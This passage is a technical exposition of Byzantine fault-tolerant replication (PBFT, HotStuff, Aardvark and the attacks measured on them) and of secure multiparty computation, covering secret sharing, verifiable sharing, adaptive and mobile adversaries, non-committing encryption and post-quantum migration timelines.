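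Sending that bundle takes the most communication. If every report covers one pending request, the bundle contains 2f + 1 proofs with 2f + 1 signatures each. It goes to n − 1 backups, which together receive 27 of these signatures for f = 1 and 13,230 for f = 10. Yin and colleagues write that the number generally grows as n³, or as n⁴ if a long run of leaders fails before one succeeds, and they call the procedure bug-prone.

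Even an efficient leader change interrupts service, because the replicas must wait for a timeout before they start replacing the old leader. *Breaking Fault Lines* (2026) reports a test of RAFTEL, a Byzantine-tolerant protocol that uses trusted hardware on some servers. The test ran 25 replicas on a wide-area network with a two-second timeout. After the leader crashed, throughput fell almost to zero, then recovered 3.3 to 3.7 seconds after the crash.

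HotStuff makes the communication needed to change leaders linear in n. Each replica signs its vote with its own key and sends it only to the leader. Using a threshold signature scheme, the leader combines 2f + 1 of these partial signatures into one short certificate that anyone can check. HotStuff's three rounds of voting and final announcement take 7(n − 1) messages under a stable leader. For f = 1 that is 21 messages, compared with PBFT's 24, and for f = 10 it is 210, compared with 1,860.

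A new HotStuff leader collects the latest certificate seen by each of n − f replicas and builds its proposal on the most recent one. It doesn't have to forward the replicas' reports as proof. Each replica protects earlier decisions by locking on a proposal when it casts its last vote for it. The replica then rejects any conflicting proposal unless it carries a certificate from a later view.

With only two rounds of voting, the protocol could stall forever. One honest replica might be locked on a certificate that no other replica has received. If the new leader receives reports from all the others, it builds on an older certificate, and the locked replica does not vote. A faulty replica can then supply the missing vote so late that only one more honest replica locks before the view ends, and the problem repeats. The third round ensures that at least f + 1 honest replicas hold the certificate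 before any replica locks, so at least one of any n − f reports includes it.

In HotStuff, a request takes nine message delays from customer to reply, compared with five in basic PBFT. Two of the additional four come from the third round, and the other two from sending votes through the leader. If each message takes 50 milliseconds, the customer waits 450 milliseconds instead of 250. The longer delay need not reduce throughput, because a pipelined version lets one vote serve as different phases of successive proposals. Tendermint, a protocol for blockchains, avoids the third round by making a new leader wait for the longest delay the network is supposed to allow, which is usually far longer than a real round trip. HotStuff-2, which Dahlia Malkhi and Kartik Nayak published in 2023, also uses two rounds, but its leader waits only if it lacks the certificate from the preceding view.

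### The bill when nothing goes wrong

Castro and Liskov tested PBFT by building a replicated file system on it. Four replicas and one client ran on identical workstations with 133 MHz processors and a 10 Mbit/s network. The benchmark simulated a programmer's work, from copying a source tree to compiling it. The replicated system took 64.48 seconds, 26% longer than the 51.07 seconds the same code took without replication.

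The paper's better-known figure is a 3% slowdown relative to the commercial version of NFS, a standard file-sharing system, which took 62.52 seconds. NFS wrote changes to disk before answering, whereas the replicated system relied on copies in several machines' memory, so the 26% figure is a better measure of how much the protocol slowed the system. That slowdown would have been larger if the client had not spent much of its time computing between requests. For an operation that did nothing, the response time rose by 309%, from 0.82 to 3.35 milliseconds. The tested library did not yet implement view changes, so these measurements apply to a system whose primary never fails.

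Much of the speed came from replacing most digital signatures with message authentication codes, which are short tags that two parties compute with a shared secret key. On the hardware of the time, a tag took about 10 microseconds, while a signature took 43 milliseconds. But a replica that accepts a message based on its own tag cannot prove to a third party that the message is genuine.

More recent comparisons also show crash-tolerant systems performing better than Byzantine-tolerant ones, but they don't give a dependable percentage for the difference. In *TRM-Raft* (2026), Raft and a modified Raft both had clearly higher throughput than PBFT under loads of up to 10,000 transactions. The modified version added signature checks and reputation scores and kept 90–95% of ordinary Raft's throughput. Its designers ran the test, so the results are weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned PBFT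 could perform.

Throughput can also rise when a protocol has stopped working properly, so measuring only speed can make a failure look like an improvement. In simulations for *QUANTAS 2 An Abstract, Concrete and Byzantine Simulator* (2026), PBFT committed 166 values with no Byzantine replicas and 134 with six that equivocated. Throughput rose sharply once there were more Byzantine replicas than PBFT can tolerate.

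### The bill under attack

PBFT guarantees that honest replicas agree and that customers eventually get an answer. In *Making Byzantine Fault Tolerant Systems Tolerate Byzantine Faults*, Clement, Wong and colleagues (2009) tested how long that answer could take by attacking prototypes of PBFT, three later protocols (Q/U, HQ and Zyzzyva) and their own design, Aardvark. The systems were mostly configured for f = 1 and ran on machines with two 3 GHz processors and a 1 Gbit/s network. The table shows how many requests they handled per second.

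| System | No attack | Client sends malformed requests | Client floods the network | Primary delays proposals by 100 ms | Replica floods the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT | 61,710 | 0 | crash | 1,097 | 251 |
| Zyzzyva | 65,999 | 0 | crash | crash | 0 |
| Q/U | 23,850 | 0 (conflicting requests from honest clients) | 23,110 | – | 19,275 |
| HQ | 7,629 | not tested | 4,470 | – | crash |
| Aardvark | 38,667 | 38,667 | 7,873 | 37,903 | 11,706 |

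The malformed requests exploited the authentication codes that a PBFT client attaches to each request, one for each replica. The attacking client made the primary's code valid and the others invalid. The primary accepted the request and proposed it, but the backups could not verify it and replaced the primary, even though it was not faulty. According to its specification, PBFT should still make some progress between such interruptions, but the prototype kept changing views and the researchers never saw the experiment finish. Zyzzyva stopped because its prototype lacked part of the recovery procedure. Flooding also exploited a weakness in the prototypes, their handling of network traffic, which better engineering could fix without changing the protocols.

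The slow primary is a problem with the protocol itself. PBFT replaces a primary that stops, but one that answers just before the timeout can remain primary. A delay of one millisecond cut PBFT's throughput to 5,041 requests per second. A primary could also single out one customer, who then got 1.25 requests per second through while each of the others averaged 1,446. These attacks could make the service useless without making the servers' records disagree.

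Aardvark differs from PBFT in three main ways. Clients sign their requests, so all replicas agree on whether a request is valid, and an authentication code that is quick to check filters out most junk before a replica checks the signature. Separate network cards and queues keep one participant's traffic from crowding out the rest. Replicas also replace the primary regularly. After a five-second grace period, the primary must deliver at least 90% of the best throughput in recent views, and this requirement keeps rising until even a good primary fails to meet it.

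Together these changes reduce peak throughput by 37% compared with PBFT. Signatures account for most of the loss, since Aardvark reached 57,405 requests per second without them. Without regular view changes it reached 39,771, only slightly more than the full design. Clement and colleagues say that a view change takes about as much work as one ordinary agreement. With four servers, this conflicts little with the n³ growth in PBFT, as the 27 signatures and 24 messages calculated above suggest, but the claim would not hold for PBFT-style view changes with 31 servers.

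The loss of peak speed may hardly matter if executing a request takes much longer than agreeing on it. PBFT spent about 16 microseconds per request on agreement. Clement and colleagues calculate that if execution takes another 100 microseconds, doubling the agreement time lowers total throughput by only about 12%.

### Replicas that fail together

The bound of f faults is useful only if replicas fail independently, which Castro and Liskov assume. To make this assumption plausible under attack, they recommend that each replica run a different implementation of the service and the operating system, with its own administrator and root password.

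Four replicas with identical code can still survive a bad disk, a corrupted memory chip, an administrator who misuses one machine, or a bug that depends on timing. PBFT kept running through one such timing bug during its developers' tests. But the replicas cannot survive a bug that a particular request always triggers. Replication requires all replicas to start in the same state and execute the same requests in the same order, so the protocol delivers the request that triggers the bug to every replica, and an intruder's exploit can spread just as easily.

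The obvious remedy is to write several versions of the program, which is called N-version programming. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simplified anti-missile system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

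Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs. The observed count is about 100 standard deviations from that prediction, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

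Some programmers had made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases at limited precision. Several overlooked one of the two possible arrangements when testing whether three points lie on a line. The same faults also appeared at different universities. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such shared faults.

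The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had less than a year's professional experience. Knight and Leveson claim only that several versions may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that they are useless. Better testing cannot easily determine how much less reliable they are. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. If a bank runs four differently written replicas with f = 1, two programs that fail on the same request exceed the bound.

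This largely explains why many data centres stay with Raft or Paxos. One company usually owns all the servers, and the same team installs the same software on each. An intruder who takes over one can often take over the others in the same way, so a fourth server adds little protection. *Visigoth Fault Tolerance* (Porto, Leitão and colleagues, 2015) proposes an intermediate model that takes advantage of the secure, predictable conditions in data centres. It treats accidental corruption separately from coordinated attacks.

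Byzantine tolerance can make ordinary outages more likely. If each server is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, a three-server Raft group loses its majority about 0.03% of the time. A four-server PBFT group also stops when two servers are down, but it has more pairs that can fail, so it is unavailable about 0.06% of the time. *Distributed Consensus Network* (2025), which models both server and link failures, also finds that crash-tolerant protocols generally fail less often than Byzantine-tolerant ones.

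The stronger guarantee is easier to justify when separate organisations run the replicas and none will let another's server control the record. The organisations already have different administrators and passwords, so an attacker must break into each one separately, unless they all run the same program.

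## Choosing how much computing power to grant the adversary

PBFT is safe only if an intruder who controls one server cannot forge another server's signature. An intruder with unlimited computing power could forge it by trying every possible private key. Protocols for computing on private data have the same weakness wherever they rely on encryption. Some protocols avoid it by using only methods that no amount of computing could break, but they usually need more of the parties to be honest.

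### Three levels of security

Each level compares the real run of a protocol with the ideal world, where a trusted party does the computing.

**Perfect security** means that the two worlds produce identical distributions, so even an adversary with unlimited computing time gains nothing. Shamir's secret sharing has this property because a single share is equally likely whatever the secret is.

**Statistical security** also allows unlimited computing, but the two distributions may differ very slightly:

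$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v \bigl|\Pr[\mathrm{IDEAL}=v]-\Pr[\mathrm{REAL}=v]\bigr| \le 2^{-\sigma}$$

Here σ is the statistical parameter introduced earlier, which bounds the chance of a lucky guess.

**Computational security** holds only against an adversary whose running time is polynomial in the key length κ. The messages may contain the whole secret, as an encrypted file does, and the only protection is the work needed to extract it.

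The computational results came first. In *How to Play Any Mental Game* (1987), Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson introduced the passive adversary. They claimed that any function can be computed by a protocol that withstands any number of passive parties or a minority of malicious ones. Their later summary, *How to Solve any Multi-Party Protocol Problem*, adds that half or more of the parties may be malicious if cheaters are allowed to halt the protocol.

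In 1988 two groups independently removed the limit on the adversary's computing power, assuming instead that each pair of parties has a private channel. *Completeness Theorems for Non-Cryptographic Fault-Tolerant Distributed Computation* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson) uses error-correcting codes and achieves perfect security. *Multiparty Unconditionally Secure Protocols* (Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård) uses zero-knowledge proofs to tolerate the same proportion of malicious parties, with a tiny chance of error. *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (Rabin and Ben-Or, 1989) tolerates a larger proportion by adding a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message from a sender.

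| Security | Adversary | Corrupted parties | Most out of 10 | Needs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Semi-honest | t < n/2 | 4 | Private channels | Ben-Or and colleagues |
| Perfect | Malicious | t < n/3 | 3 | Private channels | Ben-Or and colleagues |
| Statistical | Malicious | t < n/3 | 3 | Private channels | Chaum and colleagues |
| Statistical | Malicious | t < n/2 | 4 | Private channels, broadcast | Rabin and Ben-Or |
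| Computational | Semi-honest | t < n | 9 | Trapdoor functions | Goldreich and colleagues |
| Computational | Malicious, cannot stop the output | t < n/2 | 4 | Trapdoor functions, broadcast | Goldreich and colleagues |
| Computational | Malicious, can abort | t < n | 9 | Trapdoor functions | Goldreich and colleagues |

The function that the sender publishes in the oblivious transfer protocol described earlier is a trapdoor function.

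### Multiplying shared values

The 1988 protocols break a function into additions and multiplications. Each party splits its input into Shamir shares, and the group then computes on the shares, combining them only at the end. Suppose the group holds the values 5 and 2, each shared using a line mod 11, so that any two parties could recover them.

| Value | Polynomial | Party 1 | Party 2 | Party 3 | Party 4 |
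|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 + 2x | 7 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 + x | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Sum, 7 | 7 + 3x | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Product, 10 | 10 + 9x + 2x² | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

To add the values, each party adds its own two shares, without sending any messages. Each party can also multiply its two shares, but the results lie on a curve of degree two. Parties 1 and 2 alone would draw a line through their results, 10 and 3, and get 6 for the product. With party 3's result, they can find the degree-two curve and get the correct product, 10. In general, sharing against t corrupted parties uses polynomials of degree t. The product of two such polynomials has degree 2t, so recovering it takes 2t + 1 shares. The group therefore needs n ≥ 2t + 1, or equivalently t < n/2.

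If the parties multiplied again without reducing the degree, they would soon have too few shares to recover the result. In Ben-Or and colleagues' protocol, the parties first add random polynomials whose value at 0 is zero, because a product of two lines always factorises and so is not a random curve. They then apply a fixed linear formula to their shares to remove the high-degree terms.

A later method by Ivan Damgård and Jesper Nielsen is easier to follow in numbers. The first three parties prepare a random value that none of them knows, here 4. They share it once by the curve 4 + x + 3x², which gives shares 8, 7 and 1, and again by the line 4 + 6x, which gives 10, 5 and 0. Each party subtracts its curve share from its product share and announces the result. From the announced numbers 2, 7 and 10, the parties can compute the difference 10 − 4 = 6, but not the product, because 4 was random.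 Each party then adds 6 to its line share. The new shares 5, 0 and 6 lie on the line 10 + 6x, so the product is again shared by a line.

Without an honest majority, no method can give perfect security for every function. For example, two players may each hold a bit and want to know only whether at least one of the bits is 1. If player 1 holds a 1, the answer is 1 whatever player 2 holds, so the conversation must not reveal player 2's bit and must look the same whether that bit is 0 or 1. The same applies with the roles reversed. The input pairs (1,0), (1,1) and (0,1) must therefore all produce the same distribution of conversations. Since each player's messages depend only on its own bit, its random choices and the messages it has received, both players must behave in these conversations as they would with the opposite bit. Two players who both hold 0 would then have the same conversations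 and wrongly get the answer 1. Larger groups have the same problem if half the members can collude, because each half can act as one player.

Goldreich and colleagues get around this with oblivious transfer, whose messages contain the forbidden information but take too long to extract it from.

### Correcting false shares

Malicious parties may report false shares, so the others have to find the right polynomial in spite of them. At least n − t reported shares lie on the true polynomial. A false polynomial of degree t can meet the true one in at most t places, so it fits at most t honest shares, plus up to t false ones. The true polynomial is certain to fit more reports only if

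$$n - t > 2t \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 3t + 1$$

For one liar, this means four parties, which is why a fourth share would expose the liar in the earlier secret-sharing example. Byzantine agreement without signatures requires the same number of parties, and that bound independently rules out a protocol that works for every function over private channels alone when t ≥ n/3.

Errors in product shares are harder to correct because the product polynomial has a higher degree. Suppose party 4 reports 5 instead of 1 as its product share. The reports of parties 1, 2 and 3 still give 10, but those of parties 1, 2 and 4 fit another curve, which gives 4. Any three reports fit some curve, so nobody can tell which curve is right. Correcting product shares directly would take 4t + 1 parties, or five here.

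For the protocol to work with 3t + 1 parties, each party has to show that the number it contributes is the product of its two shares. The group can check this because it can correct errors in the original shares. This step is the most complicated part of the protocol. In *Foundations of Secure Computation*, Asharov (2014) noted that nobody had published a full proof of the 1988 result, and gave one along with a simpler way of multiplying.

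A dishonest party can also cheat earlier by dealing out shares of its input that lie on no polynomial of degree t. Verifiable secret sharing prevents this. In one version, the dealer also shares several random polynomials, the other parties choose random multipliers, and the dealer broadcasts the resulting combination of all the polynomials. Each party checks the combination against its own shares. This almost certainly exposes inconsistent shares, and the combination doesn't reveal the input. Ben-Or and colleagues also give a version with no chance of error.

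### What a tiny error makes possible

Rabin and Ben-Or raise the bound from n/3 to n/2 by making false shares recognisable. The dealer gives a party its share s together with a random number y. It gives the party that will later check the share a random non-zero number b and the sum c = s + by. The checking party learns nothing about s from b and c, because for each possible value of s exactly one y satisfies the equation.

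Suppose party 3 holds the share s = 0 and the number y = 6, and party 1 holds b = 2 and c = 1. These values match because s + by = 12, which is 1 mod 11. To pass off its share as 4, party 3 also needs a false y for which 4 + 2y = 1 mod 11, and only y = 4 works. Party 3 doesn't know b, and each of the ten possible values of b requires a different y, so its chance of guessing correctly is one in ten. With a prime slightly above 2<sup>40</sup> instead of 11, the chance would be about one in a trillion, however fast party 3's computer is.

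Party 1 can now discard a false share instead of having to outvote it. Any t + 1 true shares determine the polynomial, and 2t + 1 parties always include at least that many honest ones. The full protocol also needs the broadcast channel to deal with dishonest dealers. Rabin and Ben-Or point out that even with broadcast, some chance of error is unavoidable when t is at least n/3.

The proof of this protocol had a gap for almost ten years. *Efficient Multiparty Computations with Dishonest Minority* (Cramer, 1998) reported that, contrary to earlier belief, one of the protocol's subprotocols fails against an adversary that chooses during the run whom to corrupt. The paper also offers more efficient replacements that withstand such an adversary.

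### Proofs and arguments

A designer can also limit the computing power of the prover in an interactive proof, where a prover tries to convince a verifier that a statement is true, for example that a long calculation gave a certain result. Cryptographers call the protocol a "proof" only if even a prover with unlimited computing power would almost certainly fail to convince the verifier of a false statement. If this is guaranteed only for provers with limited computing power, they call it an "argument".

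Joe Kilian's argument from 1992 shows why the weaker demand saves work. The prover writes its evidence in a redundant form, so that evidence for a false statement would have errors in many places. It then hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one short hash is left. It sends this hash to the verifier as a commitment. The verifier asks to see a few random entries, and the prover sends each one with the hashes that connect it to the final hash. With about a million entries, each requested entry needs 20 connecting hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes. A prover with unlimited computing power could find different entries with the same hashes and choose which to send after seeing the verifier's requests.

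*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives both a proof and an argument for calculations that consult an oracle, such as a human expert whose answers the verifier can request but not derive. Both protocols assume that changing a small fraction ε of the oracle's answers would not change the result. Let D be the length of the calculation's longest chain of dependent steps, and d the number of successive levels of oracle questions. Leaving out constants, logarithmic factors and security parameters, the proof takes dD rounds of messages and the verifier asks the oracle d/ε questions. The argument takes a fixed number of rounds and 1/ε questions. For D = 1,000, d = 10 and ε = 1%, the proof takes 10,000 rounds and 1,000 questions, and the argument takes a handful of rounds and 100 questions. The omitted factors could change these figures a good deal, but the proof needs more rounds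 as D or d grows and more questions as d grows, while the argument's rounds and questions do not increase with either.

### Guarantees that expire

If someone breaks Kilian's hash function in 2040, verifiers can no longer rely on new arguments that use it, but nobody can go back and cheat a verifier who finished checking in 2026. Secrecy, however, can still be broken after the protocol ends. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) describes the threat known as "harvest now, decrypt later", in which an attacker stores encrypted data until a quantum computer can read it. The two firms may not care if their bids become readable ten years after the licence is sold, but hospitals that compute on patients' records should care about later decryption.

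No quantum computer can yet break common public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. In August 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published three standards meant to resist quantum attacks: FIPS 203 for agreeing on secret keys, and FIPS 204 and 205 for signatures. In March 2025, it chose HQC as a backup for key agreement, according to Infobae's *Qué es la criptografía poscuántica* (2026). Nine more signature schemes entered a third round of evaluation in May 2026. Smith expects this round to take about two years (*NIST Advances Nine Post-Quantum Cryptography Candidates to Next Round of Standardization*, 2026).

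On 27 October 2026 NIST finalised its timetable for retiring the old methods. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that NIST will discourage them after 2030 and prohibit them under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must switch to new key agreement by the end of 2030 and to new signatures by the end of 2031. Changing key agreement first makes sense because an attacker who breaks a key can decrypt old recordings, whereas a forged signature is useful only if someone still accepts it. NIST also warns that earlier transitions took 10 to 20 years. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Issues Post-Quantum Cryptography Transition Report* mentions hybrid systems, which combine old and new encryption, as a cautious option, though they require more computing.

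The new standards do not by themselves repair every protocol for secure computation. In the oblivious transfer of Goldreich and colleagues, the receiver's choice stays hidden even from a sender with unlimited computing power, but the bit the receiver did not choose stays hidden only as long as no one but the sender can invert the trapdoor function. If that function is RSA, a receiver who keeps the messages could read that bit later with a quantum computer.

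Perfectly secure protocols can also lose their secrecy over time, because they assume private channels. If the parties send their shares over the internet under ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper who records everything and later breaks the encryption can reconstruct the inputs. Chaum and colleagues observe that, with weaker channels, their protocol loses its unconditional secrecy but still gives correct results. They suggest delivering messages on paper or using conventional cryptography with shared secret keys. The second option is fairly resistant to quantum computers, since NIST believes its approved methods of this kind remain adequate at 128 bits or more.

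Some schemes need their computational assumption to hold only while the protocol runs. No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding, because if it fits every possible value equally well, a sender with unlimited computing power can open it to any of them. The designer can choose which property depends on computing power. Torben Pedersen's 1991 commitment scheme is perfectly hiding, and it is binding as long as the sender cannot solve the discrete logarithm problem before opening the commitment. A quantum computer could solve that problem, so new Pedersen commitments would no longer be binding, but the values in old ones would stay hidden.

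Secret sharing among separate organisations gives similar long-term protection if the channels were private and no more than t organisations ever pool their shares. A larger group could do so years later, after a merger or a court order, and would need almost no computing power to recover the secret. Deleting the shares after the run removes this risk, if the organisations actually do it.

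## Deciding which parties can be corrupted, and when

The group of parties that can collude may change after a protocol has ended, as when a merger brings old shares together, or while the protocol is running. The bounds given so far limit how many parties an adversary controls. A designer must also decide when the adversary chooses those parties and whether it can lose control of them later.

A static adversary chooses which parties to corrupt before the protocol starts. This fits an auction in which some bidders have already formed a cartel. The honest bidders don't know who belongs to it, but its membership doesn't change during the auction. An adaptive adversary chooses parties during the protocol, based on what it has seen so far, and each party it corrupts stays corrupted until the end. A hacker who watches a running system and then breaks into the machine that seems most important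 is adaptive, and so is someone who bribes an official after learning that she has the deciding vote.

A mobile adversary can lose control of parties as well as corrupt new ones. This model, which Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung introduced in 1991, suits a service that runs for years, where administrators clean one server while intruders break into another. It limits how many parties are corrupted in each period, such as a week, but not in total, so the adversary may eventually corrupt every party.

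The quorum counts for replicas also hold against an adaptive adversary, because any two quorums share an honest server no matter which servers the adversary corrupts or when. Timing matters more when a large group leaves its decisions to a few members.

### A committee of 25

Suppose 1,000 parties have to decide something and an adversary can corrupt 250 of them. If every party sends one message to every other party, a single round takes 999,000 messages. A committee of 25 needs only 600, so the group draws 25 members at random, publishes the list and lets them decide by majority.

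A static adversary has to hope that the draw gives it 13 seats. On average it gets about six. The chance of 13 or more is

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25}\frac{\binom{250}{k}\binom{750}{25-k}}{\binom{1000}{25}}\approx 0.003$$

or about one draw in 330. With a committee of 51, the chance of a corrupt majority falls to about one in 27,000.

An adaptive adversary waits for the list of committee members and then corrupts 13 of them, which gives it a majority. It succeeds every time and uses at most 13 of its 250 corruptions. Enlarging the committee to 51 members raises the number needed only to 26. The committee would need 500 members before 250 corruptions were too few for a majority, and each round would then take 249,500 messages instead of the original committee's 600.

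Secrecy can fail in the same way. *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation* (Canetti, Feige and colleagues, 1996) describes a dealer who splits a secret among a small random group, so that only the whole group can recover it, and then publishes the members' names. The group's size is the square root of the number of parties the adversary can corrupt, or about 16 in this example. A static adversary must choose whom to corrupt before the names are published, so its probability of holding all 16 shares is about one in six billion. An adaptive adversary can read the names first, then corrupt those parties and recover the secret.

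### Committees that stay hidden

The blockchain Algorand selects committee members without publishing a list of them. Each user applies a verifiable random function to public data from the blockchain, using a private key. The result looks random and nobody else can compute it, but it comes with a short proof that anyone can check. If 1,000 equal parties each joined the committee when their result fell in the lowest 2.5% of possible values, about 25 would join, and each would know only of its own selection. Algorand itself weights the selection by how much of the currency each user holds. The committee's size varies, so the protocol has to fix the required number of votes in advance.

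A committee member reveals itself by sending its vote and proof. The attacker then gains little by corrupting it, because the member has finished its work in that committee and the next step of the protocol uses a new committee. Members keep no secrets between steps except their private keys, so any user can take over.

A corrupted member could use its key to sign a second, conflicting vote for the same step. One remedy is for each member to sign with a key used only for that step and delete the key before sending the vote. The design also assumes that an attacker cannot corrupt a member as it sends its vote and take the vote back before others receive it. Even with this remedy and assumption, hiding the committee only makes an adaptive adversary depend on chance, as a static one does. A failure rate of one in 330 would still be far too high for a system that draws committees all day.

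Computing on private data is harder, because committee members hold shares that they must pass on to their successors. *Constant-Round YOSO MPC Without Setup* points out that an attacker who watches the network can target the receiver of a message as well as its sender. *YOSO* (Gentry, Halevi and colleagues, 2021) proposed a model in which each machine speaks only once. Protocols in this model also hide who will receive each message, so a member has to encrypt a share for a successor whose identity it doesn't know. NIST's 2020 summary of a workshop talk on the model describes the roles as stateless parties that can send only one message, and gives Bitcoin's consensus protocol as perhaps the best-known example of the style.

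*SCALES* calls this kind of secure computation "prohibitively expensive" in practice because its building blocks are inefficient. The paper's alternative applies the speak-once rule only to the servers that do the computing. The clients who supply the inputs publish the problem and later collect the output.

### Opening ciphertexts after the fact

Adaptive corruption also makes security harder to prove. The simulator has to play the honest parties without knowing their inputs. With a static adversary, it never has to reveal an honest party's internal state. An adaptive adversary, however, can corrupt a party partway through the protocol. The simulator learns that party's real input only then, and must produce a record of random choices that, together with the input, fits every message the party has already sent.

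Secret sharing over private channels passes this test. Suppose the simulator plays an honest dealer and has given a corrupted party 1 the share 7. The adversary then corrupts the dealer. If the dealer's input turns out to be 5, the simulator gives 5 + 2i mod 11 as the dealer's line. If the input is 9, it gives 9 + 9i mod 11, which also equals 7 at i = 1. A dealer who must withstand two corruptions would use a polynomial of degree two, which leaves the simulator even more choice. Canetti and colleagues report that the 1988 protocols of Ben-Or and colleagues and of Chaum and colleagues are adaptively secure in this setting, even if honest parties never delete anything.

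On an open network, the adversary also sees the ciphertexts that honest parties send each other. The simulator doesn't know the real messages, so it might encrypt zeros instead. If the adversary later breaks into a sender whose real message was 1, the simulator needs random choices that would have turned a 1 into the same ciphertext. Ordinary encryption has no such choices, because the receiver couldn't decrypt a ciphertext that could come from either 0 or 1. The ciphertext therefore works like a commitment to the message.

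Yoshida, Kitagawa and colleagues note in *Non-Committing Encryption with Constant Ciphertext Expansion from Standard Assumptions* that this problem makes the security proof fail for protocols such as that of Goldreich and colleagues. A failed proof doesn't by itself give an adaptive adversary a way to attack such a protocol. Still, the example of the published names shows why a designer can't assume that static security is enough.

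Canetti and colleagues solved the problem with non-committing encryption. In their scheme, a few ciphertexts can be encryptions of either 0 or 1. An honest sender almost never produces one, so decryption works. The simulator can produce one on purpose, together with two random-looking strings. Encrypting 0 with the first string or 1 with the second gives this ciphertext. Once the simulator learns the real bit, it reveals the matching string, and the adversary cannot efficiently distinguish the result from an honest encryption. Non-committing encryption can replace the private channels of the 1988 protocols, which gives adaptive security when fewer than a third of the parties are corrupted, or fewer than half with further standard techniques.

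In the original scheme, each message bit needed a ciphertext whose length grew with κ², the square of the security parameter. For κ = 128 that is 16,384 bits, ignoring constant factors, so a one-megabyte message would become about 16 gigabytes. In 2020, Yoshida and colleagues reduced the ciphertext to a constant number of bits per message bit, and Brakerski, Branco and colleagues did the same in *Constant Ciphertext-Rate Non-Committing Encryption from Standard Assumptions*. Neither result makes the public key small. In the better of Yoshida and colleagues' two versions, the key needs somewhat more than κ bits for each message bit. Brakerski and colleagues leave key size out of their measure of efficiency, partly because the parties can exchange keys before they know what they want to send.

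Nielsen (2002) shows in *Separating Random Oracle Proofs from Complexity Theoretic Proofs* that long keys are unavoidable if the receiver never replies. Suppose the adversary sees a ciphertext sent to the receiver, then breaks into the receiver and copies its secret key. The simulator had to create that ciphertext knowing only the message's length, say 1,000 bits, and must now produce a key that decrypts it to the real message. Each key decrypts the ciphertext to only one message, so the simulator needs a different key for each of the 2<sup>1000</sup> possible messages, and the key must have about 1,000 bits. The required key length grows with the total length of the messages, so a key of fixed length can't support an unlimited stream of them.

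There is an exception if the proof treats a hash function H as a random function that the simulator can define as it goes along. The sender picks a random x, applies a trapdoor function to it, and uses H(x) to mask the message. Once the simulator learns the real message, it chooses H(x) so that the ciphertext decrypts to that message. The values of a real hash function are fixed, so a proof that allows short keys in this way gives weaker assurance about the real scheme. Nielsen shows that the exception disappears if the observer who compares the real and ideal worlds can also query H.

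### Deleting the evidence

Donald Beaver and Stuart Haber had found a much cheaper solution in 1992, for parties who can reliably delete data:

1. The receiver creates a key pair and sends the public key.
2. The sender encrypts a random string of bits, called a pad, and sends it.
3. The receiver decrypts the pad. Both sides then delete everything else, including the secret key and the random choices used for encryption.
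4. When the message is ready, the sender combines it with the pad, flipping each message bit where the pad has a 1, and sends the result.

An intruder who arrives after step 3 finds the pad, but the key needed to check it against the ciphertext from step 2 is gone. If the result sent in step 4 was 1011, the simulator can claim that the pad was 1101 and the message 0110, or that the pad was 1010 and the message 0001. The parties need a new key pair once they have used up the pad, but they can use ordinary encryption.

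The weak point is deletion, because no party can check that another has deleted its data. Canetti and colleagues mention stockbrokers who keep records of their clients' orders, and operating systems that release memory without overwriting it or save snapshots for recovery. Someone could also attach a device that copies everything the protocol writes to memory. Relying on deletion is probably the better choice for an organisation that controls its own machines and keeps temporary keys out of backups. It is harder to justify when the other parties have reasons to keep records.

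### An intruder who moves from server to server

Deletion is also essential against a mobile adversary. In the earlier example, three servers hold the shares 7, 9 and 0 of the secret 5, and any two can recover it. An intruder who controls only one server at a time could copy the 7 from the first server in January, lose access to it, copy the 9 from the second in February and work out the secret.

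The servers can prevent this by refreshing their shares at the end of January. They add the values of a random line that is 0 at i = 0, so the secret stays the same. With the line 3i mod 11, the changes are as follows:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old share, from 5 + 2i | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Added value, 3i | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| New share, from 5 + 5i | 10 | 4 | 9 |

The intruder now has the old share 7 from server 1 and the new share 4 from server 2. The line through them gives 10 as the secret, which is wrong. The two shares fit every possible secret from 0 to 10, each with exactly one choice of refresh line, so the intruder learns nothing about the secret from them as long as it knows nothing about that line.

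No single server should choose the line, so each can contribute one and the servers use the sum. For instance, i, 4i and 9i add up to 14i, which is 3i mod 11. A corrupted server might contribute a line that is not 0 at i = 0, which would change the secret, so the servers use verifiable secret sharing to check the contributions.

The intruder must also be gone before the refresh begins. If it still controls server 1 then, it learns the new share 10 and can combine it with the 4 it later takes from server 2 to recover the secret 5. A server that is corrupt during a refresh therefore counts towards the limit both before and after it. Every server must also delete its old share, because an intruder who finds the old 9 on server 2 in February can combine it with the 7 from January.

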